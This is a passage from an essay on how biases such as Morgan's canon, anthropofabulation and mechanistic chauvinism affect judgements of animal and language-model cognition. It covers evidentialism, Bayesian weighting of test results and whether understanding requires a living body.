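A fair test can still lead to an unfair verdict if the judge interprets the results differently for people and animals. The primatologist Frans de Waal coined the term anthropodenial for the refusal to see humanlike traits in other animals. *The Anthropocentric Bias in Animal Cognition* (Scotto, 2024) describes it as applying Morgan's canon only to animals. Suppose a man and his dog both go to the door at six every evening, when his wife comes home. An observer who says that the man expects her but the dog merely has a habit has used two standards, unless further evidence distinguishes the two cases.

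Scotto also describes a circular search for what makes humans unique. When researchers find a supposedly unique human trait in another species, most move on to another trait instead of finding out how widespread the first one is. Specialists seldom ask with the same urgency what makes the jaguar or the condor unique.

Buckner uses "anthropofabulation" for the mistake of defining a psychological ability by what humans can do while exaggerating how well humans do it. Many psychological terms are vague, as "bald" is. Buckner remarks that someone who has just been thinking of Patrick Stewart will allow a bald person fewer hairs than someone who has been thinking of Cher. Similarly, a researcher with an impressive human example in mind may require too much before saying that an animal has a "theory of mind", the ability to attribute mental states to others.

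Derek Penn and Daniel Povinelli, who doubt that chimpanzees have this ability, use the symbol *ms* for an internal state that carries information about another creature's mental state. Buckner adds plus signs to show how reliable the state has to be:

- *ms* tracks the other's mental state with some unspecified reliability.
- *ms*+ tracks it as reliably as people typically do.
- *ms*++ tracks it as reliably as people do at their best.

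No creature tracks other minds perfectly, so somebody has to decide how much reliability is enough, and a low level can be sensible. If a subordinate animal misses the signs that a dominant one is angry, it may die, but if it runs away for no reason, it wastes only a little effort. An anger detector that often gives false alarms may therefore serve it well. Poor accuracy in such an animal need not mean that it is bad at representing anger.

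On Buckner's account, a sceptic commits anthropofabulation by assuming without argument that only the *ms*++ level is "genuine". Experiments on people show that this standard can be inflated. People give well-reasoned justifications for things they did on a whim, remember events that never happened, and overestimate their own abilities. Povinelli required chimpanzees to show abstract reasoning about mental states, even though he has conceded that people do not rely on it in most of their everyday dealings with one another.

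Comparisons with animals may make the exaggeration worse. The psychologist Bertram Malle and colleagues analysed dozens of studies and found that people cite beliefs and desires more often when explaining their own behaviour, and background, personality or circumstances more often when explaining other people's. Buckner suspects that researchers comparing humans with animals explain human behaviour in the first way and animal behaviour in the second. Memory research has a similar problem. Some sceptics hold that an animal has episodic memory, the memory of particular past events, only if it consciously replays them. But human memory largely reconstructs events, and people with memory disorders can report the feeling of remembering something that never happened.

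As a corrective, Buckner proposes David Hume's principle that when people and animals share a mental operation, the same explanation must apply to both. Hume complained that philosophers imagined thought to be more refined than animals, children and even "the common people in our own species" could manage. Buckner reads the principle as a demand for equal scepticism, so an experimenter who doubts an animal's success should examine a person's success just as closely. On this reading, what people say about their own thinking is also behaviour to explain.

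Equal scepticism does not guarantee that animals will pass. Buckner accepts standards that people typically meet and animals fail, if researchers can justify them. He also accepts that *ms*++ marks a real difference, which matters for explaining why only humans have politics or elaborate culture. But if theory of mind were defined as *ms*++, the term would apply to little of what people themselves do. According to *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, critics of neural networks risk the same mistake when they neglect how human performance is scored.

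### Two biases in judging language models

Millière and Rathkopf divide anthropocentric bias about language models into two kinds. One, which they call auxiliary oversight, is the assumption that a model that fails a test always lacks the competence the test was meant to measure. The mistake is in "always", since a failure may be good evidence that the competence is missing when nothing else explains it.

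The idea of auxiliary factors could itself seem anthropomorphic. A student's nerves can stop her from using what she knows because people have partly separate mental faculties, and language models presumably do not. Millière and Rathkopf reply that the idea does not depend on faculties. To explain how any system performs a task, researchers pick out a few causes and assume that everything else will stay stable or make little difference. When that assumption fails, performance can fall even though the mechanism that does the task is intact. For example, an animal may recognise itself in a mirror but not want to remove the mark that an experimenter has put on its body.

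They distinguish three sources of such failures in language models. The first is task demands, which are requirements a test imposes beyond the ability it is meant to measure. For example, a researcher might test a model's sensitivity to grammar by asking which of two sentences is better English, but this also requires the model to make an explicit judgement about language. The second is limited computation at answer time, because a model that has to answer at once may fail a problem it could solve in several steps. The third is interference between mechanisms. A model may have learnt a general method and still give wrong answers because another process, such as recall of memorised answers, disrupts it. Similarly, a word from one language can get in a bilingual child's way during a vocabulary test in the other.

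Millière and Rathkopf count a difficulty as auxiliary only if it lies outside the ability being tested and the failure comes from parts of the system other than those that explain its successes. The second, causal criterion is sensible for a model that succeeds in some conditions and fails in others. It is much harder to apply to a model that has never succeeded, because there is no success from which to identify the relevant parts.

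Millière and Rathkopf call the other bias mechanistic chauvinism, and it affects how people interpret a model's success. The judge sees that a model has matched or beaten the average person, learns that it works differently, and concludes that its solution must lack generality. They object that generality should be tested directly. A method of addition that works for new sums, unlike a table of memorised answers, can be competence even if no person adds that way.

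Mechanistic chauvinism resembles anthropofabulation, but it concerns how a system reaches its answers. Anthropofabulation concerns what a psychological term means and how well a subject must perform to deserve it. A judge can show either bias without the other. Rejecting a model for its strange method is mechanistic chauvinism, even if the judge set a pass mark that is realistic for humans. A judge who accepts any method but demands a perfect score, which few people would get, has committed anthropofabulation.

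### Firestone's proposals for comparing people and machines

Firestone wants researchers to interpret machines' failures as psychologists interpret those of infants and chimpanzees, considering outside constraints before drawing any conclusion. He notes that a small child would almost certainly score low on a popular measure of how "brain-like" a system's behaviour is, despite having a human brain. He makes three proposals, each based on experiments with the image classifiers of the time.

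One way to compare machines with people more fairly is to give machines human limitations. A classifier receives every detail in an image file, while a person looks at a screen through imperfect eyes. So when changes too small for people to see make a classifier mistake one object for another, this doesn't prove that machines process images in a completely different way, as some thought. Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues put a model of the human retina in front of several classifiers and looked for changes that would still fool them. To make the classifiers label a cat as a dog, the changes now had to add features that looked doglike to people too, and people who saw the picture briefly also called it a dog.

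Another proposal is to test people under the same limitations as machines. Classifiers had confidently labelled meaningless patterns as familiar things, such as a crossword puzzle. But they had to choose from a fixed list of labels and could not answer "black and white bars on a swirling background". Zhenglong Zhou and Firestone showed people the same patterns and made them choose from labels on the list. People agreed with the machines more often than chance would predict. That makes some of the labels less bizarre, although agreement above chance does not show that people and machines see the patterns alike.

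Firestone also proposes using different materials for people and machines when identical materials would favour one of them. People can recognise an object from a small patch of a photograph, but their accuracy drops sharply below a certain patch size. Classifiers' accuracy fell gradually on the same patches, and researchers inferred that only people rely on distinct, indivisible features. But they had selected the patches by testing people. When Christina Funke and colleagues selected patches by testing a machine, its accuracy dropped sharply too. The machine still needed different patches from people, so it was probably using different features, but the supposed difference in the kind of process had disappeared.

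### Whether this view can excuse any failure

One objection is that no subject could ever fail on these terms. Its defenders can blame every failure on some obstacle in the test, as some of Clever Hans's defenders did, and keep revising the test until one version produces a success. That success may come from luck or from a hint that the revision introduced by accident.

This objection is fair when nobody has tested the excuse. Pfungst's experiment with blinders refuted the excuse that Hans had lost respect for ignorant questioners. An excuse deserves credit only if it predicts something that a lack of ability would not. The explanation of the dogs' failure met this standard, because if the container distracted them, it should also have caused trouble in an easier task, and it did. An experimenter can also remove the suspected obstacle, keep the difficult part of the task, and say beforehand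 what result would count against the excuse. Subjects known to lack the ability should take the revised test as well. If they improve just as much, the revision has probably given away the answer. With a language model, researchers can also examine its internal workings, which Millière and Rathkopf consider the most direct way to find out whether an auxiliary factor caused a failure.

Some failures persist even when researchers remove such obstacles. Chimpanzees raised around English speakers do not learn to speak English, but their vocal tracts may be unsuited to it. To remove that obstacle, researchers raised a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky in a human family and taught him American Sign Language. He learnt some signs and short phrases, but his vocabulary stayed far smaller than that of children with similar experience, and he never acquired the grammar. His vocal tract cannot explain this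 failure, so Firestone thinks it is safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language. Nim was only one chimpanzee, however, so his case cannot settle the question for the species.

Firestone similarly concludes that a failure by nine image classifiers reflects a deep difference between them and people. Junkyung Kim and colleagues trained the classifiers on puzzles with simple shapes. The classifiers learnt to tell whether two shapes were touching, or whether one enclosed the other, but they did little or no better than chance at telling whether two shapes were the same. Blurring their vision to match human eyesight would hardly have helped, because people with ordinary eyesight found the task easy. A restricted list of labels does not explain the failure either, because people and classifiers had the same two choices, "same" and "different".

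## The case against any default explanation

Morgan's canon favours explanations in terms of lower processes by default. People who excuse every failure as a fault in the test presume instead that the subject has the ability. Evidentialists reject both defaults and hold that a researcher should endorse an explanation of behaviour only if the evidence supports it better than the alternatives, whether those credit the subject with more or less ability.

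In *Against Morgan's Canon*, Simon Fitzpatrick argues that researchers who study animal minds should adopt this principle and drop the canon. He counts as evidence anything that bears on a hypothesis, including what biologists know about a species' brain, way of life and close relatives. An evidentialist may therefore doubt, before running any experiment, that a fruit fly can reflect on its own thinking, but needs separate grounds to doubt that a chimpanzee can.

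### Four rules under one name

People who defend the canon do not all defend the same rule. Fitzpatrick finds four versions in the literature.

The strictest default bans any explanation of animal behaviour that mentions thoughts, beliefs or other mental states. Some behaviourists of the early 20th century read Morgan's canon this way, although Morgan allowed explanations that appeal to higher mental processes when the evidence was good enough. Calling every explanation that mentions mental states anthropomorphic assumes that only humans have them, which is the question in dispute. Even if nobody can observe an animal's mental states, that doesn't justify the ban. Physicists can't observe quarks or Higgs bosons directly either, but accept them because of what they explain.

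The mildest version of the default is a reminder to consider simpler explanations, as a lecturer might give when telling the story of Clever Hans. Fitzpatrick thinks this advice is fine but incomplete, since students seldom hear matching stories about abilities that researchers wrongly denied.

The other two versions matter more in research. Under the conservative canon, a researcher accepts the least sophisticated explanation that fits the data. Under the restraining canon, she must not accept a more sophisticated explanation while a less sophisticated one is available, but she need not accept the less sophisticated one either. Morgan himself wavered between the two. They differ from evidentialism as follows:

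| State of the evidence | Conservative canon | Restraining canon, read strictly | Evidentialism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits both explanations equally well | Accept the lower one | Do not accept the higher one | Accept neither |
| Supports the higher one better, but the lower one is still possible | Accept the lower one | Do not accept the higher one | Accept the higher one |
| Supports the lower one better, but the higher one is still possible | Accept the lower one | May accept the lower one | Accept the lower one |

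When the evidence fits both explanations equally well, anyone who follows the conservative canon uses a lack of evidence as grounds for a conclusion. The philosopher Peter Carruthers, for example, argued that simpler processes could produce the results of experiments that seem to show animals monitoring their own uncertainty, and concluded, at least provisionally, that the animals lack this ability. Fitzpatrick calls such reasoning "armchair denialism" because it treats the mere possibility of another explanation as evidence.

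Other theories may then build on the claim that an ability is absent. In *Morgan's canon is not evidence*, Samuel and Clayton (2018) raise this worry about a theory that episodic memory serves communication in humans. The theory relies heavily on the claim that other animals have no episodic memory, and they question whether Morgan's canon is a suitable foundation for claims that an ability is unique to humans.

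The restraining canon is more reasonable, because withholding judgement is the right response to evidence that fits both explanations. But on a strict reading, it also requires scientists to withhold judgement when the evidence favours the higher explanation without proving it. Since they can almost never rule out every alternative, they could hardly ever accept a higher explanation. The rule is also one-sided, because only researchers who propose a higher explanation have to eliminate the alternatives first.

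### Rival meanings of "lower"

To apply the canon, a researcher must know which explanation is the lower one. Many psychologists now rank explanations by simplicity instead of by Morgan's scale of faculties, and Voudouris, in *Cognitive Simplicity as an Idealization*, lists nine ways they have defined simplicity. A process may count as simpler because it is more common among animals, evolved earlier, uses less energy, or needs less experience to produce the behaviour. These definitions can conflict. Associative learning, for example, is common but needs a lot of experience, whereas an animal with a theory of mind might behave the same way after much less. Mercado (2016), in *Interpretations without justification*, remarks that "more sophisticated" typically means "evident in adult humans", in which case the scale measures resemblance to people.

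Voudouris illustrates the problem with a dispute about puffins. In 2020, researchers reported seeing two Atlantic puffins, one in Wales and one in Iceland, that appeared to scratch themselves with sticks. The researchers thought the birds were using tools. Critics proposed explanations they considered simpler, such as that a puffin had scratched itself by accident while playing with a stick or carrying it to a nest. Many birds scratch themselves with their beaks and few use tools, so an accident is the simpler explanation if "simpler" means more common. If "simpler" means needing no abilities beyond those the species already has, tool use is also a strong candidate, because puffins build nests, which takes fine control and some sense of what different materials are good for. To settle the dispute, researchers need better evidence about what the puffins were doing, not a ruling on which explanation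 is simpler.

Preferring the explanation with the fewest evolutionary changes can even favour crediting an animal with a more sophisticated mind, as Fitzpatrick reports from a 2005 paper by the philosopher Elliott Sober. Suppose humans and chimpanzees behave alike on some task. If both inherited a higher mechanism that evolved in their common ancestor, the explanation needs only one change. It needs two if humans evolved a higher mechanism and chimpanzees separately evolved a lower one. The explanation with fewer changes therefore credits the chimpanzee with the higher mechanism.

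The count does not always give this result. Suppose the lower mechanism is associative learning, which both species inherited from much older ancestors. Then only the higher mechanism adds a change, and it adds one whether it evolved before the two lineages separated or afterwards in humans alone. Both explanations need one change, so the count gives no reason to prefer either.

According to Voudouris, the philosopher Irina Meketa finds it circular to defend the canon by arguing that associative learning is common and therefore more probable from the start. Researchers have counted many species as associative learners because association could explain the animals' behavior and they preferred it to rival explanations. Associative learning therefore looks common partly because researchers already favored it. The psychologist Randy Gallistel has gone further, arguing that richer models of information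 processing explain even standard conditioning experiments better.

### When caution misleads

In a 2014 paper, Kristin Andrews and Brian Huss gave the name "anthropectomy" (cutting out the human) to the mistake of denying an animal a humanlike trait that it has. The best-known reason for the canon is that people credit animals with too much. Fitzpatrick replies that crediting them with too little is just as much an error, and that the conservative canon makes it more likely. A researcher who worries about crediting animals with too much can avoid doing so by staying neutral, without increasing the risk of crediting them with too little.

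For part of the 20th century, many psychologists made the second error by assuming that conditioning explained all animal behaviour. They had little direct evidence for this, and Fitzpatrick attributes their confidence to a misplaced fear of anthropomorphism.

Such caution might have prevented the discovery of the honeybee dance language. Karl von Frisch needed decades to establish that honeybees dance to tell one another where to find food. Throughout that time, a simpler explanation was available, that bees merely follow the scent of returning foragers. Fitzpatrick suspects that von Frisch might never have made his discovery if he had accepted that explanation at the outset. A defender of the restraining canon could rightly answer that von Frisch was free to investigate the idea as long as he did not yet endorse it, but researchers are less likely to spend decades on a hypothesis if their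 field treats its rival as the established view.

A default can also protect the lower explanation from scrutiny. Fitzpatrick thinks this happened to associative learning. Psychologists tested other explanations against it but seldom asked how much it could explain. Voudouris cites the philosopher Mike Dacey among those who worry that one explanation may seem simpler than another because of a misleading bias, which then influences later experiments and theories.

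Perhaps biased researchers are useful, provided that they are not all biased in the same direction. *Anthropomorphism & Anthropectomy*, which classes the canon as a principle of anthropectomy, argues that the field benefits most from competition between biased principles, so individual psychologists may follow their own hunches. An evidentialist can accept much of this. Researchers may follow hunches in choosing which hypothesis to work on, as long as the field relies on evidence in deciding which one to accept. This works only if both hypotheses have people working on them.

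### Associative learning as a contender

These objections do not justify ignoring associative learning. In *Simple Minds*, Heyes (2011) warns against both "simple-mindedness", the assumption that associative explanations should be preferred whenever they fit the data, and "association-blindness", the failure to consider them at all. She wants researchers to consider associative learning in every case without favoring it by default.

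Her main example is an experiment by Horner and colleagues with six female chimpanzees. One chimpanzee, the actor, chose plastic tokens of two colours from a bucket. One colour earned a piece of banana each for her and a partner in the next enclosure, and the other earned banana only for her. The actors chose the shared reward more often, but chose at random when no partner was present. Horner and colleagues took the results as evidence against the claim that chimpanzees are indifferent to the welfare of others.

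Heyes noticed that the banana was wrapped in paper that rustled loudly. An actor heard the rustle each time just before she ate, so she may have come to like the sound, much as Pavlov's dogs came to like the sound of a bell. A shared reward produced two rustles instead of one, so the actors might have preferred sharing without knowing or caring what their partners needed. This would also explain the random choices when no partner was there, because nobody unwrapped a second piece.

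Heyes claims only that the experiment could not exclude the rustle as the real cause. The rustle does not obviously explain why actors were more likely to share just after the partner had drawn attention to herself, for example by making a noise. Wrapping the partner's banana in something silent could test the two explanations. If the actors went on sharing as before, the second rustle could not be the reason.

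Heyes also partly answers the charge that associative learning only looks common because psychologists prefer it. Many experiments have tested for it directly. In a typical one, some animals see a flash of light just before each food pellet. Others see as many flashes and get as many pellets, but at unrelated times. If only the first group comes to respond to the light, its animals have learnt the connection, because both groups had the same exposure to light and food. Using controls this strict, researchers have confirmed that associative learning is widespread among vertebrates and have also found it in snails and flatworms.

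Associative learning matters in people too. How efficiently people learn associations helps to predict their scores on intelligence tests, and brain imaging suggests that associative learning contributes to how they weigh another person's advice. An associative explanation of a chimpanzee's behaviour is therefore a serious hypothesis, and it need not imply a low view of the chimpanzee's intelligence.

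### How comparative psychologists use the canon

Many of the philosophers' complaints depend on how researchers use the canon, so Voudouris, Farrar, Cheke and Halina surveyed 220 comparative psychologists in a study published in 2025. About half indicated that the canon, the distinction between associative and cognitive processes, or both were useful for designing control experiments. The respondents mostly read the canon as a preference for simplicity. They did not appear to think that it separates associative processes from cognitive ones, although writers in the published debate often treat it that way.

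*Morgan's ghosts* (2025), a commentary on the survey, takes the results to mean that researchers still respect the canon but now apply it more flexibly and less dogmatically. In a separate survey of 210 animal cognition researchers, more than 70 per cent considered the canon useful, though many added reservations. Respondents were wary of bias in their field but less worried about it in their own work.

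Using the canon to design controls is different from using it to choose between explanations. If researchers mainly use it to design controls, the objections to the conservative canon miss much of current practice. However, researchers' opinions do not show what they conclude when their data fit two explanations, and Carruthers, for one, did draw the conservative conclusion.

Voudouris defends looking for simpler explanations as a way to come up with hypotheses. Some birds of the crow family store food and later return for it, and psychologists have argued over whether they do this by reliving past events. Brea, Clayton and Gerstner built two computer models of such birds. In one, the bird replays memories of earlier visits to its stores before deciding where to put more food. In the other, the bird replays nothing, and its preference for each place rises or falls depending on what it found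 there. Both models reproduced the results of 28 experiments. Looking for an explanation simpler than replay had produced a precise alternative, but its simplicity was no reason to believe it.

The true explanation may be one that researchers don't usually consider. Scrub jays that have hidden food in front of another jay often move it later. Some psychologists think that the jay realises the onlooker may steal the food, and others that it has learnt to associate onlookers with theft. *The Future Is Computational Comparative Cognition* describes a simulation by Elske van der Vaart and colleagues that suggests a third possibility, that onlookers cause stress, which makes the bird hide food more. Someone who asks only whether the explanation is associative or cognitive could easily overlook this. Voudouris (2025), in *Analogies And The Associative-Cognitive Distinction In Comparative Psychology*,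 argues that the distinction is an artefact of how psychologists generate hypotheses.

### How much a test result should count

According to *Reasoning versus association in animal cognition*, the debate over whether animals reason has made little progress, and general principles like the canon will not move it forward. Evidentialism would be one more such principle if it did not indicate how much a given result should count. Probability theory supplies the rule. For two rival explanations of an AI model's success, competence and a shortcut, it is:

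odds after the result = odds before the result × P(result | competence) ÷ P(result | shortcut)

Here "odds" means how many times more probable competence is than the shortcut. P(result | competence) is the probability of the result if the model has the competence, and P(result | shortcut) is its probability if the model has only the shortcut. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the result favours competence.

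Suppose a model has solved grid puzzles in which the answer is always the middle cell of a line, and the middle cell always has the second smallest colour code. A model that understands "middle" and a model that sorts the codes will both do well. A new set of puzzles puts the second smallest code somewhere else in the line. A third set does the same but demands the answer in an unfamiliar format, which trips up models that know where the middle is. The pass rates in this table are invented for illustration:

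| Test | Pass rate with competence | Pass rate with the shortcut | A pass multiplies the odds by | A failure multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original puzzles | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 ÷ 0.9 = 1 | 0.1 ÷ 0.1 = 1 |
| New puzzles | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4 | 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25 |
| New puzzles, unfamiliar format | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 ÷ 0.2 = 1.5 | 0.7 ÷ 0.8 = 0.875 |

A pass on the original puzzles doesn't change the odds that the system is competent, however impressive it looks. On the new puzzles, a pass multiplies those odds by four and a failure divides them by four, so a judge who started at even odds would end at 80 per cent for competence after a pass and 20 per cent after a failure.

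An unfair demand, such as this unfamiliar format, weakens the evidence from both failures and passes. A failure now moves the same judge only from 50 per cent to about 47, because a competent model would probably have failed too. A pass also moves her less than before, to 60 per cent.

The rule also shows that a default matters most when the evidence is weak. Suppose a sceptic begins with odds of 1 to 9 for competence, or 10 per cent, and a believer begins with 3 to 1, or 75 per cent. Any number of passes on the original puzzles will leave both odds unchanged, so their verdicts will depend on their starting assumptions. Three passes on tests as good as the new puzzles would move the sceptic to 64 to 9, or about 88 per cent. Three failures would move the believer to 3 to 64, or about 4 per cent. These figures assume that the three tests are independent. If they all share one loophole, three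 passes may be little more informative than one.

An evidentialist still needs a starting probability, but she takes it from what people know about the particular system. She may also want a very high probability before relying on the system. A hospital might reasonably demand 99 per cent before letting a model choose treatments, because of the harm a mistake could do. It can set that threshold without believing that a model which is 80 per cent likely to be competent lacks the competence.

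Real pass rates are much harder to get. Testers can estimate the rate for a shortcut by writing a program that uses only that shortcut and running it on the test. They can estimate the rate for competence from subjects that have already shown the ability in other ways, although those subjects may find the format easier or harder than the model does. The ratio also compares only explanations that somebody has thought of. Evidence may favour competence over one shortcut by 100 to 1 while another shortcut predicts the same results.

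### Whether the canon carries over to AI models

Morgan's argument was about animals, so applying it to language models is an inference. The points below follow from how the models work, not from experiments designed to test his canon.

Which process in a language model counts as "lower" depends on the scale used to rank them. If the scale is how many cases a process covers, retrieval, in which the model recalls an answer from its training, could be the lowest. A narrow heuristic, such as adding 9 to a number by adding 10 and taking away 1, might come next, and a general algorithm that adds any two numbers would be the highest. Ranking processes by how much they store gives a different order. A table of answers for every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 999 needs a million entries, while column addition needs only the hundred sums of two single digits and a rule for carrying, so on this scale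 the general algorithm is lower than retrieval. A tester who wants to know how many cases a model can handle can give it new sums without deciding which process is lower.

The vocabulary of computing may also mislead people judging AI systems. According to *The Future Is Computational Comparative Cognition*, psychologists often assume that a hypothesis in mathematical form is simpler than one in ordinary psychological terms, and sometimes infer that the mathematical hypothesis cannot explain flexible behaviour. Everything a language model does has an exact mathematical description, so this assumption would make all its processes look lower, including any general algorithms it uses.

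As Clatterbuck and Sober reconstruct it, Morgan's argument also rested on two premises about evolution, and neither applies straightforwardly to AI systems. One is that an organism with a higher faculty must also have the lower one. But a program can add three-digit numbers correctly without storing any of the answers, so a system can have a general algorithm without retrieval. Trained networks may contain both, and Millière and Rathkopf discuss cases in which recall interferes with a general method. Still, nothing guarantees that a network with the general method also retrieves answers, so retrieval may be less probable than the algorithm.

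The other premise is that a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new advantage. Training is roughly similar, since it favours whatever makes the right next token more probable. If recall already gave the right token for every sum in the training text, a general method would improve nothing, and training would be unlikely to produce one. Recall may well be enough for a few common sums, but a model cannot easily store a very large variety of them, and a general method would then help. Training may also develop a method for one task that turns out to work for another. For a particular model, the premise therefore justifies starting with lower odds of competence only on tasks where a shortcut would have been enough during its training.

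A chimpanzee's close relationship to humans is some reason to expect similar mechanisms in both, and the spread of associative learning among vertebrates is some reason to expect it in the next vertebrate anyone studies. Language models share no ancestor with people or animals, so Sober's count of evolutionary changes cannot support a richer explanation of what they do, and the frequency of associative learning in nature cannot support a simpler one. Language models write like people, but this is only weak evidence of similar mechanisms, because they learnt from human writing. Earlier versions built by similar methods are relatives of a kind, so a shortcut found in one version is a good reason to look for it in the next, although further training may have removed it.

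The canon's usual justification, that it corrects for a bias, is uncertain here too, because a correction makes sense only if one knows the direction of the bias. Users of ELIZA credited the program with too much understanding, while Millière and Rathkopf think that researchers now tend to accept language models' failures too readily as evidence that the models lack an ability. A rule that always favours the lower explanation would reduce the first error but make the second worse.

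People judging AI models also need a default less than Morgan did, because they can often get better evidence. A tester can give the same model thousands of variants of a puzzle, starting afresh each time so that it learns nothing from earlier ones. Researchers with access to the model's internal numbers can look for the process that produced an answer, and those with the training data can check whether the answer was in it. Outsiders usually have neither kind of access to the leading commercial models. When they cannot tell from their tests whether a model is competent or using a shortcut, they should leave the question open.

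## The case for keeping human understanding as the standard

Judging whether a model understands requires some idea of what understanding looks like, and that idea comes from people. Defenders of a human standard build four different arguments on this point. One of them, if sound, would mean that no language model understands anything, while the other three are compatible with models that understand a great deal.

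### People as the only undisputed example

Millière and Rathkopf raise an objection to their own view. Human cognition may seem the only suitable yardstick for a language model, because people are the only beings that everyone agrees think with language, and because models acquire their abilities from text that people wrote.

This argument has some merit, because psychologists who test whether a person can attribute mental states to others have more than the score to go on. Millière and Buckner (2024) point out in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* that there are independent reasons to think people have this ability: it appears early in childhood, applies specifically to agents, and can vary independently of general intelligence. We have no such evidence for a model with the same score. But this is also a reason not to give models the human test unchanged, since it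 may not measure the same ability in them.

Even if people are the only undisputed example of understanding, a machine need not share all their features to understand. Boyle (2023), in *Disagreement & classification in comparative cognitive science*, uses Ingo Brigandt's notion of an investigative kind to explain how an example can guide a search without defining what researchers are looking for. An investigative kind is a group of things that researchers presume belong together because of some underlying mechanism or structure they have not yet identified.

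In Boyle's example, people began with big white bears in the Arctic that seemed to belong together, then looked for what they had in common. Geneticists explained it by ancestry and interbreeding, and ecologists by the bears' place in an ecosystem. A geneticist can count the bears of Alaska's ABC Islands as polar bears, because they descend from both polar and brown bears and can breed with either. An ecologist has good reason not to, because they are brown and adapted to their surroundings as brown bears are. Being white helped people pick out the first polar bears, but not every polar bear has to be white. Still, a classification that left out the big white bears would no longer be a classification of polar bears.

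Human understanding can play the same part in the study of machines, and people who ask whether a nonhuman has some ability usually assume this. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, searches through possible sequences of moves before choosing one, which resembles mental simulation in people. The hippocampus, a brain area, is central to human simulation, and AlphaGo doesn't have one. Anyone who thinks it worth asking whether AlphaGo simulates must therefore have in mind a category that doesn't require a hippocampus.

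How broad the category should be depends on why researchers are asking. Rats will free a caged companion, sometimes to their own disadvantage, and psychologists disagree about whether this is empathy. A medical researcher studying disorders of human empathy has reason to look for shared biology, while someone tracing how empathy arose in the human line would look at ancestry. Boyle (2020), in *Don't Ask*, argues that classifying abilities is sensible only when it serves some further theoretical interest. The researcher's interest determines which facts matter, but she still has to find out what those facts are, so the answer isn't a matter of taste.

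The search can also change what researchers think about people. Psychologists looked in animals for insight, the sudden solution of a problem after an impasse. Sceptics explained the apparent cases by processes such as associative learning, and one sceptic then explained human behaviour in a classic test of insight the same way. The "aha!" feeling may be only a reaction to a problem suddenly becoming easier, not a sign of a special way of solving it. If so, the human standard was itself mistaken. Millière and Rathkopf expect the study of language models to involve repeated revisions of this kind, which may lead to categories that fit machines better than the human ones did.

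People are the only undisputed examples of understanding, which is a good reason to start with them. But this doesn't justify rejecting a machine's method because it differs from the human one, a bias called mechanistic chauvinism.

### Whether understanding needs a living body

Some philosophers think that understanding depends on a living body that acts in the world. If they are right, a judge who denies that a language model understands isn't biased, because she has a good reason.

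One dispute about this began with Yildirim and Paul's *From task structures to world models* (2023). They credited language models with "instrumental knowledge", meaning the ability to do certain linguistic and other tasks. They then asked how far this knowledge incorporates world models, which are structured representations of the world like those they associate with people's ordinary, "worldly" knowledge.

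In their 2024 reply, *LLMs don't know anything*, Goddu, Noë and Thompson object that language models are tools. A map doesn't know the way home, and an abacus isn't good at arithmetic. The people who make and use them have the knowledge. Likewise, a language model performs its users' tasks and has no tasks of its own.

Goddu and colleagues also object that predicting is different from understanding causes. Suppose coloured lights appear on a wall in the repeating order green, yellow, red. An observer can soon predict the next colour without knowing that a traffic light outside produces the sequence, or what would change it. Goddu and colleagues hold that no amount of prediction can supply the idea of making something happen. They cite developmental research suggesting that people get this idea from experience of their own and others' goal-directed actions. They add that people, as "social,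 biological organisms", learn by making the differences they need and want to make.

That phrase is nearly all their letter contains about living bodies. Spelled out, an argument from embodiment needs something like these steps:

1. Understanding the world requires grasping what it is to make something happen.
2. Only a being that acts on needs of its own can grasp this.
3. Only living organisms have needs of their own.
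4. Language models are not living organisms, so they do not understand the world.

The point about tools adds little to these steps. A guide dog also serves a human purpose, and it may well know the way home. Goddu and colleagues could answer that the dog has purposes of its own, but then their objection to a language model would be that it lacks such purposes, not that people use it.

Millière and Rathkopf object to any definition of an ability that includes its physical basis in people. Under such a definition, a model running on silicon cannot have the ability, and no experiment could show otherwise. To keep the question open to evidence, they want researchers to compare the procedures that systems carry out, regardless of what the systems are made of.

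This reply works against the embodiment argument if "understanding" simply means something that organisms do. The argument is then only about how its proponents use a word, and gives no reason to expect a model to fail at any particular task. But its steps can also be read as factual claims that a system can come to grasp causes only by acting on its own needs, and that this grasp affects what it can do. A tester could ask what will appear on the wall if the red lamp burns out or somebody closes the curtains, and then ask similar questions about invented devices that no text describes. If systems without bodies or needs passed well-controlled tests of this kind, the results would cast serious doubt on the argument. Because this version can be tested, Millière and Rathkopf's reply does not apply to it.

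A proponent might answer that such a model has only borrowed its grasp of causes from the people who wrote its training text. Perhaps it has, since the text, unlike the lights on the wall, is full of reports of what people did and what happened next. But the proponent then concedes that a system can acquire the ability without a body, as long as people with bodies wrote the text. In some of the experiments by Beger and colleagues, models could also write and run Python programs while they worked on a puzzle, so they could try something and use the result. The proponent might object that they did so for someone else's purposes, but then the argument depends on the system having needs of its own. Needs explain why an animal cares what causes what, but it is less clear why understanding would require caring.

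Millière and Rathkopf's reply also has a weakness, because comparing only procedures assumes that what a system is made of makes no difference to whether it understands, and some believers in embodiment deny that. Either side can therefore win by how it defines understanding. To avoid this, Boyle suggests asking which category gives better explanations and predictions for the purpose at hand. A category restricted to living, acting beings may be best for explaining how babies learn about causes, but of little use for predicting which physics problems a model will get wrong.

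Boyle also describes the philosopher David Chalmers's test for whether a dispute is only about words, which is to forbid the disputed word and see whether any disagreement remains. Without the word "know", Goddu and colleagues and their opponents might still disagree about whether a model could answer the question about the burnt-out lamp. If they agreed on every prediction of this kind, much of the remaining dispute would be about how demanding the concept of knowledge is. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) defends an undemanding use of the concept. It argues that the everyday practice of ascribing knowledge and beliefs gives some support for ascribing them to language models, though further evidence could outweigh that support, and that ascribing consciousness calls for greater caution.

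In *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff criticise people who dismiss models as "just" next-token predictors without specifying what capacity they lack. Goddu and colleagues do specify one, causal understanding, and experiments can test whether models lack it. Their further claim that language models "do not really do anything at all" is much harder to test.

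### Claims that a model is humanlike

Anyone who claims that a model is humanlike needs a human standard because the claim is about people as well as the model. Vision researchers have often made such claims. In 2017, 29 of 38 teams in a yearly contest to label photographs were more than 95 per cent accurate, matching or surpassing people on the same photographs. Some researchers have since described networks of this kind as the best current models of how people recognise objects.

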